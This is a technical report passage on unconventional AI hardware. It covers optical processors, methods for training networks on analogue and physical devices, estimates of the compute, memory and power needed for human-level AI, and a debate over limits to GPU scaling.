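An optical processor represents numbers by the brightness of light. In a common design, each beam passes through an interferometer, which splits it in two, delays one half slightly, and recombines them. The delay determines how much of the light cancels out. If the phase shift is φ, the output is

P_out = P_in × cos²(φ/2)

A shift of 90 degrees lets half the light through, so it multiplies the input by a weight of 0.5. Suppose the inputs are 0.8 and 0.2, and the weights are 0.5 and 0.3. The two beams leave with brightnesses of 0.4 and 0.06, and a detector that receives both beams measures 0.46, the weighted sum of the inputs. Negative weights need a second detector and a subtraction, as in a crossbar. The light crosses the chip in a fraction of a nanosecond, and the multiplication uses almost no energy.

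Most of the energy in an optical processor goes to the electronics on either side of the optics. The system has to convert digital inputs into voltages and then into light, and convert the detectors' currents back into digital numbers. The conversion back to digital has the same trade-off between precision and energy as in an analogue memory array.

The non-linear step after each multiplication is also difficult. Light beams normally pass through each other without interacting, so one beam can't easily switch another on or off. Most designs therefore return to electronics after every layer and repeat the conversions, with their overhead. Optical parts are also much larger than transistors because they can't be much smaller than the wavelength of the light. The weights still have to come from electronic memory.

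The American company Lightmatter published one of the most complete demonstrations of an optical processor in *Nature* in April 2025. The processor ran the language model BERT, an image classifier and a program that plays Atari games almost as accurately as digital chips do. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second and drew about 80 watts. That is 0.8 trillion operations per joule, less than half the reference accelerator's figure for 16-bit numbers. The processor holds 65,536 weights at a time, so it would have to load new weights about 1.5 million times to produce one token from a model with 100 billion weights.

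Two other results from 2025 are promising in narrower ways. Lightelligence built a chip that multiplies by a 64-by-64 matrix with a delay of as little as 3 nanoseconds, and used it for optimisation problems. Microsoft researchers built an optical computer that sends signals around a loop and uses analogue electronics for the non-linear step, so it doesn't have to convert the signals to digital on each pass. They project 500 trillion operations per joule for a large version, but their networks had at most 4,096 weights.

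Optical links, which carry bits between ordinary chips and do no arithmetic, are much closer to wide use than optical processors. Data centres already connect racks with optical fibre, and in 2025 NVIDIA announced network switches with the optical converters in the same package as the switching chip. Its Groq trays also use optical links. Lightmatter's commercial products are also optical links, and Cerebras is working on an optical layer that would bond to its wafer and relieve its communication bottleneck. These links can make a cluster faster and more efficient, but each chip still has to fetch its weights from its own memory.

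### Probabilistic processors

A probabilistic processor consists of circuits called p-bits, which flip randomly between 0 and 1. An input I sets the probability of a 1, usually as 1/(1 + e^(−I)). When p-bits influence each other's inputs, their connections determine how often each combination of 0s and 1s appears, so the hardware can draw samples directly, while a digital chip would need many steps of arithmetic. In 2025 the American company Extropic estimated that such a processor could generate simple images with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU, but it based the figure on a model of the hardware and a small benchmark. A language model makes one random choice per token, after billions of multiplications, so faster sampling alone would save almost no time or energy. Probabilistic processors would matter for human-level AI only if networks built around sampling became as capable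 as today's models.

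## How networks are trained on unconventional hardware

Most of the alternative chips described so far run networks already trained on GPUs. Training on the new hardware is harder because it changes each weight many thousands of times by very small amounts. The devices that store the weights often change in coarse, uneven steps, and some wear out.

### Why training is harder than inference

The standard training method, backpropagation, has three steps in every layer. Gokmen and Haensch (2019), in *Algorithm for Training Neural Networks on Resistive Device Arrays*, describe how a crossbar can do all of them:

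1. Forward: the array multiplies the layer's inputs x by the weights W.
2. Backward: the chip applies the errors δ at the layer's outputs to the other side of the array. This multiplies them by the same weights with rows and columns swapped, and gives the errors for the layer before.
3. Update: each weight changes by the learning rate times its input times its error.

With an input of 2, an error of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001, the weight changes by 0.0002.

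Inference needs only the forward step, but training also needs converters on both sides of the array and memory to hold every layer's inputs until the errors come back. In a 60-layer network, the first layer's inputs must be stored while the signal passes through the other 59 layers and the errors return.

Training is also more sensitive to noise. Engineers can correct a finished model for the errors of a particular chip. But Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Making Analog Training Scale* that the weights and signals keep changing during training, so a correction that works now may not work later. Each bad update also affects all the calculations that follow.

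The update needs the most precision because it is often a small difference between large numbers. Suppose one training example pushes a weight up by 10.0 and another pushes it down by 9.9. The total should be 0.1, but in a common 8-bit format, numbers near 10 are a whole unit apart, so both round to 10 and the total is zero. Wu and colleagues trained a small transformer on Shakespeare and found that 8-bit weights or activations did almost no harm, but 8-bit gradients (the calculated directions of change) ruined the training.

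### Updates smaller than one step

A device with 100 levels that stores a weight between 0 and 1 can change it only in steps of about 0.01. If a training update is 0.0001, the device can't record it. A thousand such updates should raise the weight by 0.1, but if the chip rounds each one separately, the weight stays the same.

One solution is to make the full step of 0.01 with a probability of 1 in 100. After a thousand updates the weight has risen by 0.1 on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.03. Gokmen and Haensch describe how a crossbar can do this for all weights at once. The chip sends random pulses along the rows and columns, at rates that match the inputs and the errors. A cell changes only when two pulses coincide, and the chance of this is proportional to the input times the error.

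A more accurate solution is to add up the small changes in ordinary digital memory. Wu and colleagues keep a number H for each weight and repeat three operations:

H ← H + requested change
N = H / step size, rounded towards zero
H ← H − N × step size

The chip then applies N pulses to the device. In the example, N stays at zero for 99 updates. At the hundredth, H reaches 0.01, the device gets one pulse, and H returns to zero. This also reduces wear, because the chip writes to the device once instead of 100 times.

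The drawback is that conventional hardware still does much of the work. For 100 billion weights, H takes up 200 GB at two bytes per weight, and the chip has to read and rewrite it at every update. In this design a digital processor also calculates the gradients, which takes 2 of the 6 FLOP that training needs per weight and token. So even if the analogue steps took no time or energy, the savings on matrix multiplication could not exceed a factor of three unless the digital part also improved.

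In simulations based on measurements of electrochemical memory cells, Wu and colleagues used this method to train transformers with 6.8 to 123.6 million weights from scratch on web text. The largest model is about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019. The loss, a measure of prediction error, fell with the number of weights N as N^(−0.231), compared with N^(−0.238) for digital training. The analogue models were worse at every size. In one comparison, the digital model had a perplexity of about 95 and the analogue one about 130.

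The similar exponents are encouraging, but they come from five model sizes with a single run each. The simulated converters had 16 bits for inputs and 9 for outputs, and Wu and colleagues didn't model the converters' energy, area or delay. The result therefore suggests that the algorithm can work on imperfect devices, but it isn't evidence that the hardware would be efficient.

A capacitor beside each cell can also collect small weight changes before the chip transfers them to lasting memory. In 2018 an IBM group led by Stefano Ambrogio trained networks with up to 204,900 synapses this way and matched software's accuracy on small image datasets. The group used real phase-change cells but simulated the capacitor circuits.

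### Tiki-Taka and uneven devices

Many devices don't move up and down by equal amounts. In Gokmen and Haensch's example, a pulse changes a weight w by

up: +0.001 × (1 − 1.66w)
down: −0.001 × (1 + 1.66w)

When the weight w is 0.3, a pulse up adds 0.0005 and a pulse down subtracts 0.0015, so one of each lowers the weight by 0.001 instead of cancelling out. The two steps are equal in size only at the symmetry point, which is zero in this example.

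This is a particular problem near the end of training. When a weight reaches its best value, different training examples still push it up and down, and the pushes average out to zero, but with uneven steps they move the weight back towards the symmetry point. *Dynamic Symmetric Point Tracking* (2026) notes that this generally happens even with infinitely fine steps.

Gokmen and Haensch's Tiki-Taka algorithm splits each weight matrix into two arrays, A and C:

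1. The forward and backward steps use a weighted sum of A and C.
2. All updates from the training examples go to A.
3. At intervals, the chip reads one column of A and adds a fraction of it to the same column of C.

Random updates pull A back to zero, while consistent updates in one direction move it away, so what remains in A is mostly a real trend. C accumulates these trends, and it drifts little because the chip seldom writes to it.

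In simulations of a network with about 235,000 weights, ordinary training on uneven devices gave an error of about 15% on handwritten digits. Tiki-Taka reduced it to about 2%, the same as digital training. The simulations assumed that every weight's zero matched its device's symmetry point. *Fast offset corrected in-memory training* (Rasch, Carta and colleagues, 2023) reports that the second version of Tiki-Taka still needs this match to be nearly perfect. The paper proposes two successors that use choppers, which reverse the sign of a signal at intervals so that a constant offset cancels out.

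Tiki-Taka also needs fairly fine conductance steps. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) say in *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* that training usually requires at least 8-bit devices, while resistive cells offer about 4 bits in practice. They represent each weight with several arrays that work like decimal places. With ten levels per cell, three arrays could store 0.4, 0.03 and 0.007 to make 0.437. Each finer array learns to correct the error the coarser ones leave.

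One simulation had most of the roughly 21 million weights of ResNet-34, an image classifier, on 4-level devices. The network's task was to sort the small photographs in the CIFAR-100 dataset into 100 categories.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tiki-Taka, first version | 9.8% |
| Tiki-Taka, second version | 11.3% |
| Eight arrays per weight | 69.6% |
| Digital accumulation | 70.3% |

Digital accumulation was the most accurate method in all of their comparisons, beating the best multi-array version by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. Li and colleagues argue that the arrays are still preferable because, by their estimate, each update is over 30 times as fast and needs very little digital memory. But eight arrays need eight times as many cells as one, and nobody has shown that the method works for language models, for which Wu and colleagues think digital gradients are necessary.

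### Software training and physics-aware training

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to train in software and copy the weights to the device. IBM's phase-change chips got their weights this way. It works well when an ordinary neural network with some added noise is a good model of the hardware. For less regular hardware, the computer has to simulate the physics, which typically takes much more computation than training an ordinary network, according to the review *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024). The simulation also leaves out some of the device's flaws.

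In physics-aware training, the real device does the forward pass and a digital model does only the backward pass. Suppose a device has one setting θ and outputs 2.4θ, but the digital model predicts 2θ. The target output is 6. Training only in software would give θ = 3, at which the real device outputs 7.2. Physics-aware training measures this output and finds an error of 1.2. It multiplies the error by the model's slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, then lowers θ by the result, 0.24. The output falls to about 6.6, and further rounds bring θ to 2.5, where the output is 6. This works despite the error in the model's slope because the slope has the correct sign, so each update moves θ in the right direction.

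Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2021), in *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm*, compared physics-aware training with software training on a system that passed laser pulses through a crystal five times. The system had about 250 adjustable physical parameters and 10 digital ones, and it had to identify spoken vowels from 12 measured frequencies. Physics-aware training reached 93% accuracy. Software training reached only about 40%, even though its digital model of the crystal was very accurate, because small errors in the model built up from one pass to the next.

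The team also classified handwritten digits with three real devices. A vibrating metal plate got 87% right, close to what a simple linear classifier can do. A circuit with a transistor got 93%. The laser system combined with a digital layer got 97%, compared with about 90% for the digital operations alone. Momeni and colleagues report that physics-aware training has since worked on an optical device with 10,000 parameters.

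Physics-aware training can make a device accurate enough for efficient inference, but training itself remains inefficient because the backward pass, which involves most of the arithmetic, still runs on a conventional computer. Each device also needs a digital model and its own training. A self-assembled network would be especially hard to model because researchers can't measure its junctions individually.

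### Surrogate gradients for spiking networks

Backpropagation is hard to apply to spiking networks because a neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 when its voltage reaches the threshold. Everywhere else, a small change in a weight does not affect the output, so the gradient is zero and does not indicate how to adjust the weight.

A surrogate gradient replaces this zero with the slope of a smooth curve. The neuron still produces ordinary spikes in the forward pass. In the backward pass, for a neuron with a threshold of 1, the computer might use

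slope = 1 / (1 + 10 × |v − 1|)²

The slope is 0.39 at a voltage v of 0.94, because a slightly larger weight would have made the neuron fire. It is only 0.03 at a voltage of 0.49. As in physics-aware training, an approximate slope is often good enough.

Training a spiking network with surrogate gradients takes a lot of memory, because the computer has to store every neuron's voltage at every time step until the backward pass. Researchers therefore usually train on GPUs and copy the finished weights to the spiking chip. The language model SpikeGPT is one of the larger networks trained with surrogate gradients.

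### Training without a backward pass

Some methods simplify the backward pass or do without it. Feedback alignment sends the errors back through fixed random weights, so the hardware doesn't have to run its arrays in reverse. Momeni and colleagues report that this usually lowers accuracy, especially in convolutional and recurrent networks. Another approach treats the device as a black box. The experimenter changes each parameter slightly in turn and measures the effect on the error. This works on almost any device, including a self-assembled network, but a network with 100 billion weights would need 100 billion measurements for one complete gradient. Changing all the parameters at once is faster but gives a much noisier estimate of the gradient.

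Equilibrium propagation uses the fact that some physical systems settle into a state of lowest energy. Training has two phases. In the free phase, the experimenter applies the input and lets the system settle. In the nudged phase, the experimenter pushes the output slightly towards the correct answer and lets the system settle again. Each connection then changes according to the difference between its states in the two phases.

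Take two resistors in a row between 1 volt and ground, both with a conductance of 1. The output is the voltage between them, 0.5 volts, and the target is 0.6. The update rule for this circuit is

change in conductance = (free voltage)² − (nudged voltage)²

| | Free | Nudged | New conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper resistor | 0.50 V | 0.48 V | 1.020 |
| Lower resistor | 0.50 V | 0.52 V | 0.980 |

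With the new conductances, the output is 0.51 volts, closer to the target. Each resistor's adjustment depended only on its own voltage, and no computer had to calculate a gradient.

Equilibrium propagation is difficult to implement in hardware because each connection's free state has to be stored during the nudged phase. Two hardware demonstrations stored it in external memory. One of them, on a quantum annealer made by D-Wave, classified handwritten digits as accurately as software. Other groups have built two copies of the same resistor network, one for each phase, but the copies have to match. In simulation, equilibrium propagation has trained convolutional networks on shrunken photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection.

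Momeni and colleagues say that such methods could use 10,000 times less energy than training on GPUs. That would be a much larger gain than digital accumulation or physics-aware training could offer, because all the training would happen in the hardware. But it isn't clear how to build a transformer as a system that settles into equilibrium, and the hardware has to settle twice for each training example.

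### Local rules and magnetic junctions

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity is a learning rule from neuroscience in which a synapse strengthens if its input neuron spikes shortly before its output neuron, and weakens if the order is reversed. The rule needs no labeled examples and no error signal from other layers, so simple circuits can carry it out.

Joseph Friedman's team at the University of Texas at Dallas applied a version of Hebbian learning to magnetic memory cells made by Everspin (Zhou, Edwards and colleagues, 2023, *Neuromorphic Hebbian learning with magnetic tunnel junction synapses*). A magnetic cell has only two states, so it can't become slightly stronger. Instead, each learning pulse had about a one-in-three chance of flipping the cell. Over many pulses, this has the same effect as the random steps described earlier.

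The physical network had eight cells, which connected four inputs to two output neurons. The team repeatedly showed it two four-pixel images. When an output neuron fired, its cells with an active input received a strengthening pulse, and its other cells received a weakening one. Both neurons started with the same weights. After nine presentations, each had learned to recognise a different image. The cells adjusted through their own physics, but the team operated the switches by hand instead of using neuron circuits.

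In a simulation with handwritten digits, the same rule reached 90% accuracy with 10,000 output neurons. Each neuron had eight cells per pixel, for a total of about 63 million cells. The linear classifier mentioned earlier is slightly more accurate with far fewer weights, but it needs labelled examples to learn from. This network learned without labels and used them only afterwards, to identify which digit each neuron had learned.

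Local rules suit devices that have to adapt to new signals after they leave the factory. They work less well in deep networks, because an early layer receives no signal showing whether its changes improved the final answer. Some newer methods give each layer its own training goal, and on conventional computers these have matched backpropagation in classification tasks with up to 100 categories. Momeni and colleagues say it is far from clear that physical versions can do this beyond small laboratory demonstrations.

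Self-assembled networks depend on simple methods of this kind. Caravelli and colleagues see this dependence as an advantage, but it rules out most of the methods that have been used to train large networks.

### The gap between devices and simulations

The table compares the largest networks from these experiments.

| Method | On physical devices | In simulation or on GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Software training, then copying | 45 million weights, speech | 3.8 billion weights, language |
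| Accumulating small updates | 204,900 synapses, images (partly simulated) | 123.6 million weights, language |
| Tiki-Taka and multiple arrays | Small resistive arrays | 21 million weights, images |
| Physics-aware training | 10,000 parameters | |
| Surrogate gradients | | 216 million weights, language |
| Equilibrium propagation | Handwritten digits | Shrunken ImageNet photographs |
| Spike timing in magnetic cells | 8 cells, two images | 63 million cells, digits |

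The largest physical network in the table learned its weights in software. Among those that learned on the devices themselves, the largest had about 200,000 synapses. A model with 100 billion weights has 500,000 times as many. In their 2024 review, Momeni and colleagues concluded that no method for physical networks had matched backpropagation in scale and performance. Wu and colleagues have since narrowed that gap in simulation, but not in hardware.

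### How software favours GPUs

Part of this gap comes from GPUs' head start. Wright and colleagues trace deep learning's wide adoption to 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues showed that GPUs could train large image classifiers efficiently. Researchers then developed methods that ran well on GPUs. Transformers, for example, replaced recurrent networks partly because they can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which keeps a GPU busy. Chipmakers also designed for the methods that had succeeded, and in 2022 NVIDIA added circuits to its H100 specifically for transformers. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker named this effect the "hardware lottery", because an idea can succeed by suiting the available hardware and software rather than by being the best.

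New hardware has to support training methods developed on GPUs. Most language models are trained with Adam or a similar optimiser, which keeps running averages for every weight and uses them to set the size of each update. This is easy with digital memory but hard inside an analogue array, and earlier analogue designs used a simpler rule. When Wu and colleagues tried one of these earlier designs on their transformers, the models predicted tokens no better than random guessing among about 50,000 options. Switching to Adam helped only slightly, and the models learned properly only after the team also changed how the chip scales its signals and sets its starting weights.

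Researchers also have to test new training methods on GPUs, where simulating an analogue device takes more computation than training an ordinary network of the same size. This keeps the tests small. Without a large analogue training chip, researchers can't easily get evidence from large models, and companies have little reason to build the chip until they have that evidence.

Software can also lower this barrier. Wright and colleagues controlled their laser, metal plate and circuit from PyTorch, a standard tool for programming neural networks, which treated each device as another layer. Inference chips such as Groq's avoid the problem because they run models already trained on GPUs.

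GPUs dominate training partly because of existing software and partly because backpropagation with precise digital numbers works better than any alternative tested so far. A physical method would need to save a lot of energy or time to make up for its lower accuracy.

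## Whether the combined hardware is enough for human-level AI

One Rubin chip has a peak speed of 1.75 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 17 times the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks would more likely than not be enough to match the brain. This comparison leaves out memory, bandwidth, training and cost.

### Running a human-level system

The table shows how many Rubin chips would supply different amounts of computation, memory and bandwidth at peak.

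| Assumption about the brain | Amount | Rubin chips |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's central estimate | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1 |
| Top of his range from counting spikes | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 6 |
| Level he gives a less than 10% chance of being too low | 10²¹ FLOP/s | 57,000 |
| Simulating the electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10²² FLOP/s | 570,000 |
| Byrnes's upper limit for what a brain has learned | 100 GB | 1 |
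| One byte for each synapse | 100 to 1,000 TB | 350 to 3,500 |
| One byte fetched for each of 10¹⁴ spikes per second | 100 TB/s | 6 |
| Dense network with 10¹⁵ entries, read 100 times per second | 100,000 TB/s | 5,200 |

The largest AI data centre tracked by the research organisation Epoch AI is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Its peak computing power equals that of 1.475 million NVIDIA H100 chips. At about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit FLOP/s per chip, that is 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, equivalent to 167,000 Rubin chips. This is enough for everything in the table except the electrical simulation. Real programs achieve closer to a fifth of peak, and at that rate Colossus 2 would also fall short of 10²¹ FLOP/s.

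Memory often requires more chips than arithmetic does. Six chips can do 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but storing one byte per synapse takes at least 350 chips. They would also have enough bandwidth. HBM delivers at least 32 bytes at a time, so fetching scattered single bytes wastes most of the bandwidth, but the chips could still handle 2 × 10¹⁴ spikes per second.

AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) compares the cost of hardware with human wages. If a person earns roughly $100 an hour, hardware that does the same work around the clock for three years can cost up to $2.6 million without exceeding that hourly rate. AI Impacts puts the brain at 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so a dollar has to buy 0.4 to 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In its last update, in 2020, it gave a 30% chance that hardware had already reached this level and a 45% chance that it would do so by 2040.

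Chips alone now pass this test under most assumptions. According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips in late 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second (operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number). That is about 9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 17 × 10¹⁰ with 8-bit numbers.

A working data centre costs more than its chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists an expansion of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, on 1 November 2026. It added 100,800 NVIDIA B300 chips and 206 megawatts, at a cost of $7.8 billion. That is about 2 kilowatts and $77,000 per chip. A B300 has as much memory as a Rubin chip and performs about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit FLOP/s.

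| Memory needed | B300 chips | Cost to build | Electricity per hour, at 10 cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GB | 1 | $77,000 | $0.20 |
| 10 TB | 35 | $2.7 million | $7 |
| 100 TB | 350 | $27 million | $71 |
| 1,000 TB | 3,500 | $270 million | $710 |

AI Impacts' budget of $2.6 million therefore buys almost 10 TB of memory and covers the 20 chips needed for 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A system with one byte of memory per synapse would cost 10 to 100 times that budget if it did the work of only one person.

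Copies with identical weights could share the memory. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per copy, 350 chips could do the arithmetic for 1,750 copies, which lowers the cost to about $15,000 per copy, plus memory for each copy's current work. Copies that stored different things they had learned in their weights couldn't share memory this way.

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* mentions a much worse case, in which every robot an AI controls remotely needs 10,000 high-end GPUs. At Abilene's prices, the hardware for one robot would cost $770 million. But even 1,000 TB of weights would require only about a third of that number of chips.

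### Training one

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for a real training run was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's language model Grok 4. That is 500 times what a brain would do in 30 years at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and five times what it would do at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The table shows how long different amounts of training would take on Colossus 2, using 16-bit numbers at 20% of peak speed.

| Training run | FLOP | Time on Colossus 2 |
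|---|---|---|
| 30 years of a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ | 1 hour |
| 30 years of a brain at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10²⁶ | 4 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 20 days |
| Language model with 10¹⁴ weights | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 130 years |
| Repeating evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10 trillion years |

If a system could learn as efficiently as a person, hardware would not be an obstacle. Companies already use more computation to train a model than a human brain performs in a lifetime, and the resulting models still can't do everything people can.

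The fourth row assumes that a human-level system needs as many weights as the brain has synapses but learns like today's language models. A common rule for training these models efficiently is to use 20 tokens per weight, so 10¹⁴ weights would need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which is probably more than all the usable text people have published. The last row uses Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate of the computation in all nervous systems over the course of evolution. Nobody could repeat that much computation by brute force, though engineers might find a similar result with far less searching.

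Epoch AI reports that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Seven more doublings would take about four years and reduce 130 years to one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* projects that, if the trend in training runs continues, the largest training run two years after its publication could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents, only 1.7 times the size of Colossus 2.

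### Power compared with the brain

At peak efficiency, the reference accelerator needs 131 watts for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The brain uses 20 watts, so the two would be equally efficient if the brain did 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the chips would need 13 kilowatts, 660 times as much as the brain.

The difference is much larger for training. A brain uses about 5 megawatt-hours over 30 years. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on H100 chips running at 20 to 30% of their peak efficiency would use roughly 330 to 500 gigawatt-hours, at least 60,000 times as much. Most of this gap comes from the amount of computation. Even chips that needed a hundredth of the energy per FLOP would use hundreds of times as much energy as the brain.

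### Why gains don't multiply

Energy savings from new hardware apply only to the part of the work that it improves. If that part takes a share f of the energy, and new hardware makes it s times as efficient, the whole system improves by

gain = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Suppose moving data takes 60% of a system's energy. Making data movement 100 times as efficient would make the whole system 2.46 times as efficient, and eliminating the energy used to move data would make it 2.5 times as efficient.

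Combining two technologies helps more than using either alone, but the combined gain is less than the product of their separate gains. In the next table, data movement takes 60% of the energy, arithmetic 25%, and everything else 15%.

| Change | Energy left | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Data movement 10 times as efficient | 46% | 2.2 times |
| Arithmetic 10 times as efficient | 77.5% | 1.3 times |
| Both | 23.5% | 4.3 times |
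| Both free | 15% | 6.7 times |

The two factors of ten do not combine into a gain of 100. The shares are only illustrative, because they depend on the chip and on how many users share each fetched weight. By the earlier rough calculation, HBM uses about 470 of a Rubin chip's 2,300 watts, so a memory that used no energy would make the chip only 1.26 times as energy-efficient.

The savings from some technologies also overlap. More efficient HBM and in-memory processors both reduce the energy used to fetch weights, so a system with in-memory processors gains little from better HBM. Other technologies work against each other. For example, a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights at a time, but an in-memory chip needs cells for all of them.

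Cerebras's wafer has about 1,100 times the memory bandwidth of a Rubin chip, but it ran Kimi K2.6 only 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest cloud service.

### What has been combined so far

Companies have so far sold combinations that keep conventional digital arithmetic. The more unusual combinations are laboratory chips or simulations.

| Combination | Status |
|---|---|
| GPUs with HBM and processors with SRAM (Rubin and Groq 3) | On sale |
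| Arithmetic units inside DRAM stacks (Samsung's HBM-PIM) | Built, but not standard in data centres |
| Phase-change memory that does arithmetic (IBM's Hermes) | Built, with 4.2 million weights per chip |
| Resistive memory and nanotube transistors on top of silicon logic | Prototype built, with gains above 4 times only simulated or projected |
| Nanowire network with an output layer in resistive memory | Output layer built, network simulated |
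| Gain-cell attention in a language model | Simulated |
| Training transformers in electrochemical memory | Simulated from device measurements |

Researchers have not yet combined a self-assembled network, a new memory and an unconventional processor in a machine that can run a useful language model. In the closest experiments, an ordinary computer reads the output of a nanowire network.

Earlier devices took very different amounts of time to get from the laboratory to a product.

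| Device | First demonstration or design | First significant product | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM | 1966 | 1970 | 4 |
| Flash | 1984 | 1988 | 4 |
| Magnetic memory | 1995 | 2006 | 11 |
| Phase-change memory | 1968 | About 2010 | About 40 |
| Carbon-nanotube transistors | 1998 | None in volume by 2026 | Over 28 |
| Self-assembled networks | About 2012 | None by 2026 | Over 14 |

DRAM and flash reached the market quickly partly because they used the silicon transistors that factories already made. Devices that needed unfamiliar materials took longer, and most still sell only in small capacities. A technology that exists only as single devices in 2026 is therefore unlikely to supply much of the world's AI computing before the late 2030s. Digital in-memory computing and 3D packaging could arrive much sooner because they use established materials.

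### How fast conventional chips improve

New hardware has to compete with the chips that will be on sale when it is ready. Epoch AI estimates that chips' performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval: 36 to 66%), which means it doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI earlier reported 30% a year. Performance per dollar has risen unevenly, growing only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling each year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation.

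Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the trend for energy efficiency and puts the H100 at 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit FLOP/s per watt. If that rate continues, a laboratory device ten times as energy-efficient as today's leading hardware would lose that advantage in about seven years.

The trend seems to have slowed with Rubin, at least at a fixed precision. At its reported power of 2.3 kilowatts, Rubin performs 1.7 × 10¹² 16-bit FLOP/s per watt, only about 24% more than the H100, which came out four years earlier. In 8-bit format, it performs 2.7 times as many operations per watt as the H100, a gain of about 28% a year. The 16-bit figure partly reflects NVIDIA's choice to give more of the chip to short number formats, but formats can't keep getting shorter.

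### Physical limits

The reference accelerator is far from the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. It uses 0.13 pJ per FLOP, about 44 million times that minimum. If one FLOP erases a thousand bits, which is a guess, the chip is 44,000 times above the limit, and closing the gap would take about 32 years if energy efficiency improved by 40% a year.

Transistors and wires will limit energy savings much sooner. Charging a circuit takes energy proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage. Until about 2005, manufacturers lowered the voltage as they made transistors smaller. It has since stayed near 0.7 volts in processors, because an ordinary transistor at room temperature needs at least 0.06 volts for every tenfold change in current. Changing the current by a factor of 100,000 therefore takes at least 0.3 volts, before any safety margin. Even if designers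 could halve the voltage, the charging energy would fall only by a factor of four.

Wires benefit less than transistors from miniaturisation. A millimetre of wiring on a chip has a capacitance of roughly 0.2 picofarads, however small the transistors are. Charging it to 0.7 volts takes about 0.1 pJ, nearly as much energy as a complete 8-bit FLOP takes on the reference accelerator. This is the physical reason for putting memory on top of the processor or doing arithmetic inside the memory.

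Power supply limits the largest systems. Epoch AI gives 1.246 gigawatts for the computing equipment in Colossus 2 and 15.7 gigawatts for the equipment at all 99 sites in its database. Cooling and other overhead raise the total for the 99 sites to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

If the largest site's computing power keeps doubling every seven months while efficiency rises by 40% a year, the largest site will need 2.3 times as much electrical power each year. In three years, it would need 16 gigawatts, slightly more than those 99 sites have today. Grid connections and power plants usually take years to build, so the growth of single sites will probably slow before then. Companies can link several sites for one training run, but this doesn't reduce the total power needed. More efficient hardware would therefore be valuable even if existing chips are fast enough. The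 shortage of HBM also limits how many chips companies can buy in the near term.

### Dettmers and Fu

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), the computer scientist Tim Dettmers takes such limits as evidence that AGI won't happen at all. His definition of AGI is stricter than this report's definition of human-level AI, because his AGI must also do physical work. Part of his case is that training data for robots are too expensive to collect, but that wouldn't prevent an AI from doing purely cognitive work.

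Dettmers's argument about hardware begins with the difficulty of moving information. Smaller transistors let designers fit far more arithmetic units on a chip than its memory can supply, because data still have to cross the chip. He says that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018 and have since depended on improvements that can happen only once, such as HBM, matrix units and shorter number formats. He also argues that steady progress in AI requires exponentially growing resources. Better GPUs used to cover that growth, but without them spending has to grow exponentially. In December 2025 he expected scaling to continue for only one or two more years.

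The underlying physics is sound, but he overstates it when he says the difficulty of moving data grows with the square of the distance. The delay in a plain wire grows that way, because a longer wire has both more resistance and more capacitance. But designers put amplifiers along the wire, which makes delay and energy roughly proportional to length.

His date of 2018 is also hard to reconcile with prices. Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's GB300 from 2025 delivers 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 from 2016, and Epoch's price data imply that it delivers 2.3 times as much as the H100. Part of this gain comes from using shorter numbers. The GB300 is three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, and at 8 bits its advantage over the H100 shrinks to about 1.6 times. Rubin's small gain at 16 bits also fits his argument.

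An end to GPU improvement would make human-level AI impossible only if such AI needed far more computation than people could get from systems built with present chips. Most of the brain estimates suggest that it doesn't, although the example with 10¹⁴ weights shows how it could if learning stays inefficient.

Dettmers's essay doesn't consider alternatives to GPUs. A reader objected in the comments that memristive hardware could be orders of magnitude more efficient. If Dettmers is right about data movement, hardware that reduces it matters more, though the limits on combined gains make a total improvement of that size unlikely.

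Dan Fu of the University of California, San Diego, who also leads low-level GPU software development at Together AI, replied that people use existing chips badly. Together AI's summary, *Research POV* (2025), says that leading training runs often reach only about 20% of the chips' peak performance and that inference is often below 10%. Fu also points out that the models in use at any time were trained on older hardware, so the effect of the newest clusters isn't visible yet. The two debated their essays on the MAD Podcast in *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

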